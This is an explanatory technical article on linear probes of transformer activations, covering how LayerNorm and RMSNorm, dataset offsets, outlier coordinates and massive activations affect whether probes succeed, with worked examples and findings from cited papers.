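# When and why linear probes fail on normalised transformer activations

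## What does a linear probe read, and what does normalisation do to it?

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained on the internal numbers of a frozen neural network to test whether those numbers reveal some property of the input. Probes are a standard tool for studying transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. For example, a probe might use these numbers to detect that a statement is false or that a photograph contains a pedestrian. A high score is evidence that the network contains the information in an easily usable form. A low score is harder to interpret, because the network may lack the information or the researcher may have fitted the probe badly.

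One proposed reason for bad fits is normalisation, which transformers apply repeatedly to keep their activations at a manageable size. On this view, normalisation leaves the activations far from zero and on uneven scales, where a linear probe does poorly. How far this holds depends on where in the network the probe reads and what normalisation does to the activations there.

### Activations and the residual stream

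A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers called coordinates. It then passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Attention blocks carry information from one token to another, and feed-forward blocks work on each token separately. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one point in the stack. It has 768 coordinates in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. We can picture an activation as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and the activations from a thousand sentences as a cloud of points.

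Each transformer block computes an output from a token's vector and adds it back, so the vector becomes a running sum as it passes through the network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's embedding (its starting vector) plus the output of every block so far, and what one block adds stays there unless a later block cancels it. The residual stream is a natural place to put a probe because it combines the work of all the layers below in one vector.

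### The linear probe

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes for image networks, a year before the transformer. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to each layer's activations h to predict the image's label, without changing the network. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. In ResNet-50, a network for classifying photographs, the probe's error fell almost without interruption, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block.

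The network computes each layer from the one before, so later layers cannot contain more information about the photograph than earlier ones. The information does become easier for a linear rule to extract in later layers. A probe measures how easy this is, and a layer can contain information that no linear probe will find.

For a yes-or-no property, the probe computes a single score, w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a vector with one weight for each coordinate of h, and b is a constant called the intercept. The dot product w·h multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. A positive score means yes. Suppose a toy model has activations of three numbers, and produces (6, 3, 1) at the end of a true statement and (6, 1, 2) at the end of a false one. With w = (1, 1, −1) and b = −6.5, the true statement scores 6 + 3 − 1 − 6.5 = 1.5 and the false one scores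 6 + 1 − 2 − 6.5 = −1.5, so the probe classifies both correctly. Without the intercept, the same weights give scores of 8 and 5, so the probe classifies both statements as true. The points that score zero form a flat boundary, which has to pass through the origin if there is no intercept.

Researchers find w and b in several ways. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability (1.5 becomes 0.82) and finds the weights that make the known labels most probable. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) uses it, with a penalty on large weights, to test a GPT-2 model's internal reasoning steps for signs of misalignment. Ridge regression treats the labels as numbers and minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses a close relative of ridge regression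 to estimate how common a token is from the activations of Pythia, a family of open models.

The difference of class means sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative examples, so it needs no search. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) pairs this direction with a threshold halfway between the two classes' mean scores, which serves as an intercept. In the toy example, w = (0, 2, −1), and the first weight is 0 because both activations have a 6 in that position. The scores are 5 and 0, so the threshold is 2.5.

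Alain and Bengio point out that fitting a softmax classifier is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the global one. Even so, a probe trained for a fixed number of steps may fall short of the best possible probe. Alain and Bengio accepted the shortfall because they wanted intuition about networks more than exact measurements, but most of the dispute over normalisation concerns this gap.

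### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Because every block adds to the residual stream, its numbers can grow large, and large numbers can make training unstable. Transformers therefore rescale vectors as they go, and two formulas dominate. For a vector x, let m be the average of its own coordinates and s their standard deviation, which is the square root of the average of (xᵢ − m)². Then

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − m)/s + β

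where ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The gain γ and the shift β are vectors that the model learns in training and then applies identically to every token. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a cheaper substitute that subtracts nothing:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/r

where r, the root mean square, is the square root of the average of xᵢ². (Implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

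As an example, we can normalise x = (9, 1, 3, 3) with every gain equal to 1 and no shift. The coordinates average 4, so their deviations from the mean are (5, −3, −1, −1). The squared deviations add up to 36, so s = √(36/4) = 3, and LayerNorm returns (1.67, −1, −0.33, −0.33). The squares of the original coordinates add up to 100, so r = √(100/4) = 5, and RMSNorm returns (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6). Both outputs have length 2, the square root of the number of coordinates.

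Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, describe the same arithmetic geometrically. LayerNorm removes the part of the vector that points along (1, 1, …, 1), scales the remainder to length one, and multiplies it by the square root of the number of coordinates. RMSNorm skips the first step. The two formulas agree when a vector's coordinates average zero, which is nearly the case in trained models. Gupta and colleagues passed a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models, and in all but GPT-2 XL the activations before normalisation were on average at right angles to (1, 1, …, 1). LayerNorm's subtraction therefore usually removes very little, so it does little to re-centre off-centre activations.

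Older model families mostly use LayerNorm. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) lists GPT-2, BERT, OPT, BLOOM and the first Phi models as examples, and Pythia and GPT-J also use it. T5, Phi-3 and Qwen2 use RMSNorm. *Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek use RMSNorm too, as do most open-weight language models since 2023.

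### Where the probe reads

For a probe, the position of the normalisation matters more than the formula. The original 2017 transformer used post-norm, which normalises the residual stream itself after each block adds its output. Later models switched to pre-norm, which normalises the input to each block and adds one extra normalisation after the last layer (*A Survey of Transformers*, 2021). *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement that has since spread, in which the model normalises both the input and the output of each block.

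| Arrangement | New stream after one block | Normalisation of the stream itself | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | Norm(x + Block(x)) | After every block | Original transformer, BERT |
| Pre-norm | x + Block(Norm(x)) | None until the final layer | GPT-2, Llama 3 |
| Peri-LN | x + Norm(Block(Norm(x))) | None between blocks, only on each addition | Gemma 2, Gemma 3 |

In a pre-norm model, each block normalises a copy of the residual stream, works on that copy, and adds its result to the unnormalised original. A probe on the residual stream of Llama 3 therefore reads raw sums. In an earlier version of the geometric paper under the same title, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) found that the length of these vectors grows with depth and differs widely between tokens. In the normalised copies, the spread of lengths was 10 to 100 times smaller, depending on the model. So a probe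 "at layer 12" can mean a probe on the residual stream or on the normalised copy that the next block reads.

Between the blocks of a post-norm model, a probe can only read the normalised vector, because that vector is the residual stream. The next block adds its output to it.

Peri-LN models, like pre-norm ones, leave the running sum unnormalised, but they regulate the size of the vector each block adds to it. Kim and colleagues trained models of up to 3.2 billion parameters in all three arrangements. The variance of the stream stayed roughly constant with depth under post-norm, grew exponentially under pre-norm, and grew about linearly under Peri-LN. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that also normalises both the input and output of each block. The gain on each block's output starts at 1/√L for a network of L layers, so deeper networks begin training with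 smaller additions.

Sources classify OLMo 2 differently. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists it as a Peri-LN model, as do Kim and colleagues, while Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, describes its RMSNorm as being in a post-norm-like position inside the residual path. This difference matters little for probing, because under both descriptions the RMSNorm normalises what a block adds and not the resulting sum.

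A probe can also read the vector after the final normalisation. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) deliberately included this vector in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, where they tested small models for concepts such as the presence of a pedestrian. Only a linear map separates the vector from the model's output, so they reason that a concept that is not linearly readable there can no longer influence the answer, whereas a concept that is not readable at an earlier layer might become readable later.

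### Two kinds of centring

LayerNorm is often described as giving activations zero mean and unit variance. *Ulterior Motives* lists a preprocessing step in its probe settings with the same description, "zero mean, unit variance", but the two operations are different, and the difference is central to this subject.

Activations can be arranged in a table with one row for each token and one column for each coordinate. LayerNorm averages the coordinates within each row and subtracts that single number from each of them, which is coordinate centring. Dataset centring averages each column over all the tokens in the training set, which gives the mean activation vector μ, and subtracts μ from every row. Standardising also divides each column by its standard deviation. *Ulterior Motives* preprocesses its activations by standardising them.

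Coordinate centring does not move the cloud of activations to the origin. We can see this by adding two more tokens to the worked example, again with gains of 1 and no shift.

| Token | Activation | After LayerNorm | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 1, 3, 3) | (1.67, −1, −0.33, −0.33) | (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6) |
| B | (9, 3, 1, 3) | (1.67, −0.33, −1, −0.33) | (1.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6) |
| C | (9, 3, 3, 1) | (1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1) | (1.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2) |
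| Mean activation | (9, 2.33, 2.33, 2.33) | (1.67, −0.56, −0.56, −0.56) | (1.8, 0.47, 0.47, 0.47) |

After LayerNorm, each token's coordinates average zero, but the mean activation μ over the three tokens still has length 1.92. Each activation has length 2, so nearly all of it is common to all three tokens. The activations differ only in the small remainder left after subtracting μ, which for token A is (0, −0.44, 0.22, 0.22), with length 0.54. After RMSNorm, the mean activation has a similar length, 1.97.

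A dataset can also have a mean of zero when the coordinates of each vector do not. The vectors (2, 2, 2, 2) and (−2, −2, −2, −2) average to the zero vector, but their coordinates average 2 and −2. LayerNorm would turn both into the zero vector, making them indistinguishable.

Batch normalisation, an older method common in image networks, works down the columns, using one mean and one variance per coordinate across all vectors. Gupta and colleagues identify this as its key difference from LayerNorm, which computes a separate mean and variance for each vector. Zhang and Sennrich express the same point as an invariance. Adding the same vector to every input in a dataset leaves the output of batch normalisation unchanged but changes the outputs of LayerNorm and RMSNorm. LayerNorm's learned shift β could cancel the mean activation, but the formula does not require this, and β could just as well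 move the activations further from the origin.

Real transformers have a large mean activation, which is one reason Wang and colleagues subtract it before fitting any probe. Its exact size and whether normalisation affects it are empirical questions.

### The hypothesis and its parts

The claim that normalisation makes linear probes fail combines three possible causes: an offset, an unequal scale and a division. Each can occur without the others, and each leads to different predictions about probe failure.

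The offset claim is that the activations form a cloud far from the origin and the probe fails to place its boundary there. If so, the damage should appear in probes that have no intercept, or whose training stopped before the intercept reached a suitable value. Fitting b properly or subtracting μ should repair it, and centring should add almost nothing for a probe whose intercept was already well fitted. This problem is hard to blame on normalisation, because LayerNorm and RMSNorm only fail to remove an offset that already exists. In a pre-norm model, neither is applied to the residual stream itself, so any influence there must be indirect, through the way the model learned to use its normalised copies.

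Unequal scale means that some coordinates vary far more than others across the dataset. Gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, then progresses quickly in some directions and slowly in others. A penalty on large weights also restricts the coordinates with small values most, because they need large weights to affect the probe's output. Theodoridis and colleagues come close to stating this part of the hypothesis, though they do not attribute the differences in scale to normalisation. They saw that the variances of individual coordinates could differ substantially across layers, and suspected that this might make the fit harder and comparisons between layers less reliable. They therefore standardised their activations, whereas most of the earlier work they cite had used raw ones. They also observe that standardising cannot change whether a separating boundary exists, provided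 that the probe has an intercept. Standardising should therefore help a probe that stopped short of its optimum or has a heavy penalty, but a probe without a penalty, solved exactly on plenty of data, should score the same either way.

Both formulas divide each vector by a number computed from that vector alone. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) identifies this division as the only nonlinear step. Engineers can fold the subtraction, the gain and the shift into the weights of neighbouring layers, but the division has to be computed afresh for every token. A probe can compensate for an offset or a stretched coordinate with a suitable choice of w and b, because these changes are the same for all tokens, but it cannot multiply one token by 3 and the next by 50. If a property shows only in a vector's length, division destroys it, and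 neither centring nor longer training will bring it back. A probe on the residual stream should then succeed where an equally well-fitted probe on the normalised copy fails. Early evidence points against a large effect. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), probes on activations rescaled to unit length scored almost as well as probes on the raw ones, and probes that received only the length stayed near chance.

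A low score caused by an offset or unequal scales would be a probe failure, meaning that it comes from how the probe was built or trained and a better probe would fix it. If the division in normalisation removed the property, that would be a representation failure, because the activation would no longer hold the information. Standardising removes the offset and evens out the scales in one step, so a probe that improves after standardising may have suffered from either problem. Only a comparison with plain dataset centring can separate the two.

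## Why are activations off-centre, and is normalisation the cause?

Measurements on several model families confirm that transformer activations lie far from the origin. It is less clear whether normalisation causes this, because most experiments that changed or removed normalisation tracked individual coordinates with very large values rather than the mean of all the activations.

### How far from the origin?

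An offset matters only in relation to the spread of the cloud. If the mean activation μ has length 100, the cloud is badly off-centre when its points lie about 10 away from μ, and only slightly off-centre when they lie about 1,000 away. The average squared length of the activations splits exactly into these two parts:

average of ‖h‖² = ‖μ‖² + average of ‖h − μ‖²

We can call the fraction that comes from ‖μ‖² the mean's share. It is 0 when the cloud surrounds the origin evenly, and it approaches 1 when all the activations are nearly the same vector. In the earlier three-token example, the mean's share after LayerNorm was 0.93. If the activations have similar lengths, the share is also close to the average cosine similarity between two randomly chosen activations. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

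In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured the offset at every layer of GPT-2 small, which uses LayerNorm, and Gemma-2-2B, which uses RMSNorm. They ran a large collection of web pages through each model and took the 1,000 most frequent tokens. They averaged the residual stream over all occurrences of each token, then averaged the 1,000 results to find the centre of the cloud. The table shows four depths, with the mean's share estimated from the ratio as 1/(1 + ratio²).

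| Model and depth | Length of the mean | Average distance from the mean | Ratio of distance to length | Mean's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, embedding | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.12 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2, after block 1 | 34.8 | 26.6 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2, after block 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2, after block 12 (last) | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2, embedding | 25.5 | 78.3 | 3.07 | 0.10 |
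| Gemma-2, after block 1 | 33.8 | 66.8 | 1.97 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2, after block 13 | 94.5 | 65.5 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2, after block 26 (last) | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The mean grows with depth in both models, but the spread grows too, so the ratio changes less than the raw lengths do. In GPT-2 the ratio stays near 0.8 until the ninth block and then drops steeply. Gemma-2 starts with a mild offset that becomes dominant by the middle of the network. These figures somewhat overstate the offset for individual tokens, because averaging all the occurrences of a word cancels the variation from its context. Single activations therefore lie further from the centre than the averages do.

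*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found a smaller offset in Pythia-160M. The paper grouped layer 6 activations into clusters and measured the cosine similarity between cluster centres. The average was 0.362 on the raw activations and 0.002 after subtracting the dataset mean. In DINOv2, an image transformer, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001, so the offset is not limited to language models.

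Brzozowski and Chung compare the effect to looking at a distant galaxy, whose stars all lie in almost the same direction from Earth however far apart they are. Centring forces the average dot product between vectors to be close to zero whatever the shape of the cloud, so the fall to zero is less informative than the original figure of 0.362, which corresponds to a mean's share of roughly a third.

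The offset also grows during training. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B, a small RMSNorm model, after 10,000 and 170,000 training steps. The mean's share rose in every layer they profiled. Late in training, nearly all the token activations entering the feed-forward block in layer 27 had projections of the same sign onto the direction of μ, so almost every token lay on the same side of the origin along that direction. The mean also had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the single direction that accounted for most of the activations' squared length.

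### Anisotropy, outlier coordinates and massive activations

People discussing normalisation and probing often conflate the offset with three other features of transformer activations. These features overlap, but subtracting μ affects each differently.

| Feature | What it looks like | Effect of subtracting μ |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | All activations contain the same large vector | Removes it |
| Anisotropy | Activations concentrate around a few directions | Removes only the part that comes from the offset |
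| Outlier coordinate | One coordinate is far larger than the rest at most tokens | Removes its constant part and leaves its variation |
| Massive activation | One coordinate has an enormous value at a few tokens | Barely changes it |

Anisotropy is the broadest term. An offset causes it, because every activation then points roughly along μ. A cloud of activations with a mean of zero can also be anisotropic if it stretches much further in one direction than in the others, like a cigar centred on the origin. Centring does not remove this stretch. The average cosine similarity cannot detect it, because tokens at opposite ends of the cigar have similarities near −1, which cancel the similarities near 1 between tokens at the same end.

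Outlier coordinates, which some researchers call rogue dimensions or outlier features, are few but very large. Adler and colleagues counted the coordinates whose typical size exceeded 15 times the layer's median in at least one layer. They found 10 out of 768 in GPT-2, 25 out of 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, 14 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 53 out of 5,120 in Qwen-3-14B. These coordinates take nearly the same value for every token, so they contribute heavily to μ. They also largely determine the number by which LayerNorm or RMSNorm divides the vector, so they affect every other coordinate.

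Massive activations are rarer still. By a common rule of thumb, a single value counts as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median in its layer. It usually occurs at the first token or at a delimiter such as a full stop. Activations at these tokens can be much longer than average. In Llama-3-8B, Gupta and colleagues recorded an average length of 12 before normalisation and a maximum of 549. In GPT-2 XL, the average was 237 and the maximum was 7,186.

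A massive activation differs from an offset in that subtracting the mean barely reduces it. Suppose one coordinate is 5,000 at one token in 500 and close to 0 at the others. Its mean is about 10 and its standard deviation about 223. Subtracting the mean moves the ordinary tokens from about 0 to about −10 and the extreme one from 5,000 to about 4,990. Standardising then divides the coordinate by 223, which shrinks any small differences among the ordinary tokens.

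*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) tracked massive activations through the training of nine Pythia models. None of the models had them at the start. By the end, the ratio of the largest value to the median was 83 in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 at 1.4 billion parameters and 3,200 at 12 billion. In the middle layers the ratio mostly kept rising until training stopped, while in the earliest and latest layers it tended to peak early and then decline. The models used LayerNorm from the first step, so its formula alone does not produce massive activations; the model has to learn weights that create them.

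### How the mean builds up

Cao and colleagues explain the offset in three stages, starting with word frequency. None of the stages requires normalisation. The mean activation at the input is the sum of p(v)E(v) over the vocabulary, where p(v) is the frequency of token v in the text and E(v) is its embedding. A few very common tokens dominate this sum. They also receive far more updates during training than rare tokens, which makes their embeddings point in similar directions, so the sum does not cancel to zero.

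The network's nonlinear functions then add to the mean. A feed-forward block applies a function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A coordinate that is equally often 1 and −1 averages 0 before ReLU and 0.5 after it. The smoother functions in recent models have a similar effect because they suppress negative values more than positive ones. Attention contributes too, because its softmax puts extra weight on vectors that already align with one another.

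Finally, the mean accumulates in the residual stream because each block adds its own mean output to the mean already there. When we average over the dataset, differences between tokens partly cancel, but whatever a block adds to every token remains in the average in full.

The evidence for this account is suggestive. Cao and colleagues found that the mean's share was higher after the attention softmax than before it, and likewise for the feed-forward nonlinearity. These are observations of trained models, and changing word frequencies or using symmetric nonlinearities would test the causes more directly. Older results on simpler models support a source outside normalisation. Cao and colleagues cite Mu and Viswanath (2018), who found dominant shared directions in static word embeddings, which have one vector per word and no layers to normalise. Removing those directions made the vectors more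 evenly spread and better at measuring similarity of meaning. Ethayarajh (2019) found activations confined to a narrow cone in BERT and GPT-2, and also in ELMo, which is a recurrent network.

Normalisation can still create an offset in the normalised copy that each block reads. Take one vector (4, 0) and four vectors (−1, 0), which average to zero. RMSNorm gives all five the same length, so they become (1.41, 0) and four copies of (−1.41, 0). The long vector no longer balances the four short ones, and the average moves to (−0.85, 0). This example shows only that the effect is possible. Some of the offset exists before any block normalises its copy, since the mean's share is already 0.44 in GPT-2's embeddings. In Gemma-2's embeddings it is only 0.10, so most of that model's offset develops later, where the normalised copies could play a part.

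### How a massive activation forms

The case for blaming normalisation is stronger for massive activations, because researchers have traced their formation to a specific RMSNorm and the feed-forward block after it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) found that they emerge abruptly at one layer, which is layer 2 in Mistral-7B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 7 in Qwen3-4B.

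In Qwen3-4B the enormous values appear at the first token. Up to layer 7, RMSNorm amplifies the first token about as much as the others. At layer 7 it gives the first token a much longer output because of the learned gain γ, which multiplies each coordinate after the division has equalised the lengths. A token whose values sit in high-gain coordinates therefore comes out longer. For example, suppose the gains are (3, 1) and the inputs are (5, 0) and (0, 5). The division gives both vectors a length of 1.41, but the gains turn them into (4.24, 0) and (0, 1.41). Shi and colleagues showed that the first token's values at layer 7 sit in high-gain coordinates much more than other tokens' values do.

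The feed-forward block then amplifies the same token far more strongly, leaving it hundreds or thousands of times larger than the others. The residual stream carries the resulting vector through the later layers with little change. The vector also points in nearly the same direction for different inputs, whether a mathematics problem or an open-ended passage.

Shi and colleagues separately removed the RMSNorm and the feed-forward block from layer 7 of the trained model. Without the RMSNorm, the massive activation still appeared and persisted, but it was much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, large values arose in the middle layers but faded in the deeper ones. The feed-forward block therefore creates and sustains the massive activation, and the RMSNorm increases its size. Because the model's parts had already adapted to each other, the test does not show whether a model trained from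 the start without RMSNorm would develop massive activations in another way.

### Why skipping coordinate centring makes little difference

Gupta and colleagues measured the angles between activations and the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1), the direction that LayerNorm removes by subtracting the mean. RMSNorm omits this subtraction, but the measured angles are evidence against the idea that this makes RMSNorm models' activations more off-centre and harder to probe.

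| Model | Normalisation | Average angle to the all-ones vector before normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 101.5° |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | LayerNorm | 89.6° |
| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm | 89.9° |
| GPT-J 6B | LayerNorm | 88.7° |
| Pythia-6.9B | LayerNorm | 89.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | RMSNorm | 89.5° |
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 90.0° |

At these average angles, subtracting the mean would remove about 4% of a vector's squared length in GPT-2 XL and less than 0.1% in the other six models. Vectors in the two Llama models are nearly perpendicular to the all-ones vector even though those models don't subtract the mean. Gupta and colleagues point out that this is expected by default, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

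Coordinate centring offers little protection against an offset because it removes only the component along the all-ones vector. That is one direction among thousands, and μ can be very long while staying perpendicular to it. In the figures from Adler and colleagues, the LayerNorm model (GPT-2) is more off-centre than the RMSNorm model (Gemma-2), with a mean's share of 0.92 against 0.70. This shows that coordinate centring does not prevent an offset. It does not show that LayerNorm makes the offset worse, because the two models differ in many other ways.

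*Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) adds a mathematical argument that some transformers can replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm without changing their output. If we subtract the average of each weight-matrix column from that column, every vector the matrix produces has coordinates that average zero. The mean subtraction in a later LayerNorm then has no effect, so RMSNorm gives the same result. The paper's conversion procedure covers every LayerNorm in GPT-2, BERT and several other older models. The converted models' residual-stream vectors differ from the originals only along the all-ones direction.

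The same paper reports one result that favours LayerNorm. In small image classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, LayerNorm kept the length of the final layer's input within a narrower range than RMSNorm did. These networks were plain stacks of layers, not transformers, and without LayerNorm's subtraction the average of each vector's coordinates varied widely. Coordinate centring therefore had something to remove, which is rarely true in the language models that Gupta and colleagues measured. A narrower range of lengths also does not bring μ closer to the origin.

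### Changing the formula

If one part of LayerNorm causes outlier coordinates, removing that part should eliminate them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6, a value in the extreme tail, at least once in a large test batch.

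Elhage and colleagues were puzzled that large values lined up with individual coordinates. Each block reads from and writes to the residual stream through weight matrices that could use any set of directions, so a strong signal should normally spread across many coordinates. LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause because it subtracts the coordinates' mean and gives each coordinate its own gain. They trained a model without the subtraction and with a single gain for the whole vector. It performed as well as the original, and its outliers were as extreme or slightly more so.

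They then applied a fixed random rotation whenever a block read from or wrote to the stream, so that the blocks computed in different coordinates from those in which the stream stored its vectors. The model trained equally well. The outliers appeared in the blocks' coordinates and no longer in the stored ones. When every read and write used a different rotation, only slight traces of outliers remained.

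The results ruled out LayerNorm's special treatment of coordinates as the cause and made rounding errors unlikely. The main remaining candidate was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues said they had not proved this.

Their experiment has limited bearing on the offset, because a rotation changes which coordinates hold the large values but leaves the length of μ and the spread of the cloud unchanged. A model can lose all its outlier coordinates this way and remain just as off-centre. The finding matters more for standardising, which rescales each coordinate separately. Brzozowski and Chung object to standardising on the grounds that the residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary. In an ordinary trained model they are not entirely arbitrary, because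 training gives some of them much larger values than others.

### Training without normalisation

He, Noci and colleagues (*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, NeurIPS 2024) removed the normalisation layers and measured outliers with a form of kurtosis. They computed the root mean square s(j) of each coordinate j over all tokens, then divided the mean of s(j)⁴ across coordinates by the square of the mean of s(j)². The result is 1 when all coordinates are equally large and equals the number of coordinates when only one is non-zero.

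They first compared four versions of a 130-million-parameter model: pre-norm with LayerNorm, pre-norm with RMSNorm, pre-norm with RMSNorm without learned gains, and post-norm with LayerNorm. All four developed strong outliers. The version without learned gains had the highest kurtosis, so gains cannot be the general cause, even though they contribute to massive activations in Qwen3-4B.

He and colleagues then designed a block without the usual normalisation layers, called the Outlier Protected block. It multiplies each block's output by a small constant before adding it to the stream, and it stops attention from collapsing onto single tokens. This safeguard is usually a normalisation inside the attention calculation, so the model still contains some normalisation. At 1.2 billion parameters, a model built from these blocks predicted text as well as a standard LayerNorm model. At 7 billion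 parameters, the standard model's kurtosis rose above 600, while the new model's stayed below 10 with the same training loss.

The training algorithm had an effect of similar size. One of the algorithms, SOAP, is a relative of Adam that rotates the weights into better-suited coordinates before adjusting the step sizes. He et al. trained 125-million-parameter models with each combination of block and algorithm, using the same learning rate and no dropout, and measured kurtosis averaged across layers.

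| | AdamW (a standard version of Adam) | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard block with LayerNorm | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Outlier Protected block | 12.0 | 1.2 |

Removing normalisation cut the kurtosis to about a fifth, and changing the optimiser cut it to about a twelfth even with LayerNorm in place. He and colleagues conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalisation layers and optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight. This fits Elhage and colleagues' suspicion about Adam. It also refines their conclusion about LayerNorm, since they changed its formula but kept the division.

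The same paper comes closest to testing the offset itself. He and colleagues tracked the average correlation between the activations of different tokens, which they computed as the average dot product after rescaling the whole dataset. This is the mean's share under another name. They connected it to outliers through an identity. Let X be the table of activations, with one row per token and one column per coordinate. Then

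sum of squared entries of XᵀX = sum of squared entries of XXᵀ

Each entry of XXᵀ is the dot product of two tokens' activations, so the entries are large when all tokens share a large common vector. The squared entries of XᵀX have the same sum as those of XXᵀ, so they must be large in total too. Each entry of XᵀX is a dot product between two coordinates across tokens, so the sum can be large because a few coordinates are very large or because many coordinates are strongly correlated. An offset therefore makes outlier coordinates more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

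In models with either kind of block, layers with higher kurtosis tended to have higher correlation between tokens. In the 1.2-billion-parameter LayerNorm model, for example, the layer whose kurtosis exceeded 1,000 also had an average correlation that peaked above 0.8. This pattern suggests that removing normalisation can reduce the offset in the worst-affected layers. But the Outlier Protected block also shrinks what it adds to the residual stream. When He and colleagues made a similar change to a model that kept LayerNorm, the correlation between tokens fell and the outliers shrank, particularly in the early layers. Some of the benefit must therefore come from the smaller additions rather than the absence of normalisation.

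### Removing LayerNorm from a finished model

Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2 after training. They replaced each token's standard deviation with a fixed average over many tokens, and kept the mean subtraction, the gain and the shift. Replacing every LayerNorm at once ruined the model, so they replaced them one at a time and fine-tuned the model for a few steps after each change, 300 to 800 in all.

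The resulting models predicted text almost as well as the best versions that kept LayerNorm. On a filtered collection of varied text, their loss was 0.03 higher for GPT-2 XL and at most 0.10 higher for the other sizes. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. The models also became overconfident, partly because certain neurons that normally adjust confidence do so through LayerNorm's division and had no effect once it was removed.

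The largest change was at the first token. In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the length of its activation vector grew from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between 300 and 500 throughout, similar to other tokens. Baroni and colleagues had penalised differences in length between tokens during training, but they saw the same change in runs without the penalty. A simple explanation is that a block without normalisation reads each vector at its full length, so a token ten times longer than the rest would disrupt the block's computation.

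Many attention heads in GPT-2 direct much of their attention to the first token regardless of the text, a pattern called an attention sink. When the first token's activation no longer had its extreme length, the proportion of heads that gave the token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%, so the extreme length is not necessary for most attention sinks.

This experiment is good evidence that the division sustains the first token's extreme length in GPT-2, but it is less informative about the offset. Baroni and colleagues measured lengths, and vectors can have moderate, similar lengths and still have a mean far from zero. Their models had also learned almost everything with LayerNorm in place, so an offset that formed earlier could easily persist through a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

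### How much can we blame on normalisation?

Normalisation's role is clearest in the extreme values. In Qwen3-4B, an RMSNorm enlarges the massive activation that a feed-forward block creates, and in GPT-2 the first token's activation is no longer oversized when LayerNorm's division is removed. Normalisation's role in outlier coordinates is less clear. They become much smaller without normalisation layers, but also with a different training algorithm, and LayerNorm's subtraction and learned gains are not responsible for them.

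Word frequency, asymmetric nonlinear functions and the accumulation of shared outputs in the residual stream are better-supported causes of the offset than normalisation, which may contribute indirectly. In a pre-norm model, each block reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream, so the stream can grow without disrupting the blocks. This would fit the steep rise of the mean in GPT-2's last layers and its steadier growth in Gemma-2, which also normalises each block's output before adding it to the stream. However, two models that differ in size, training data and design are too few to confirm this explanation.

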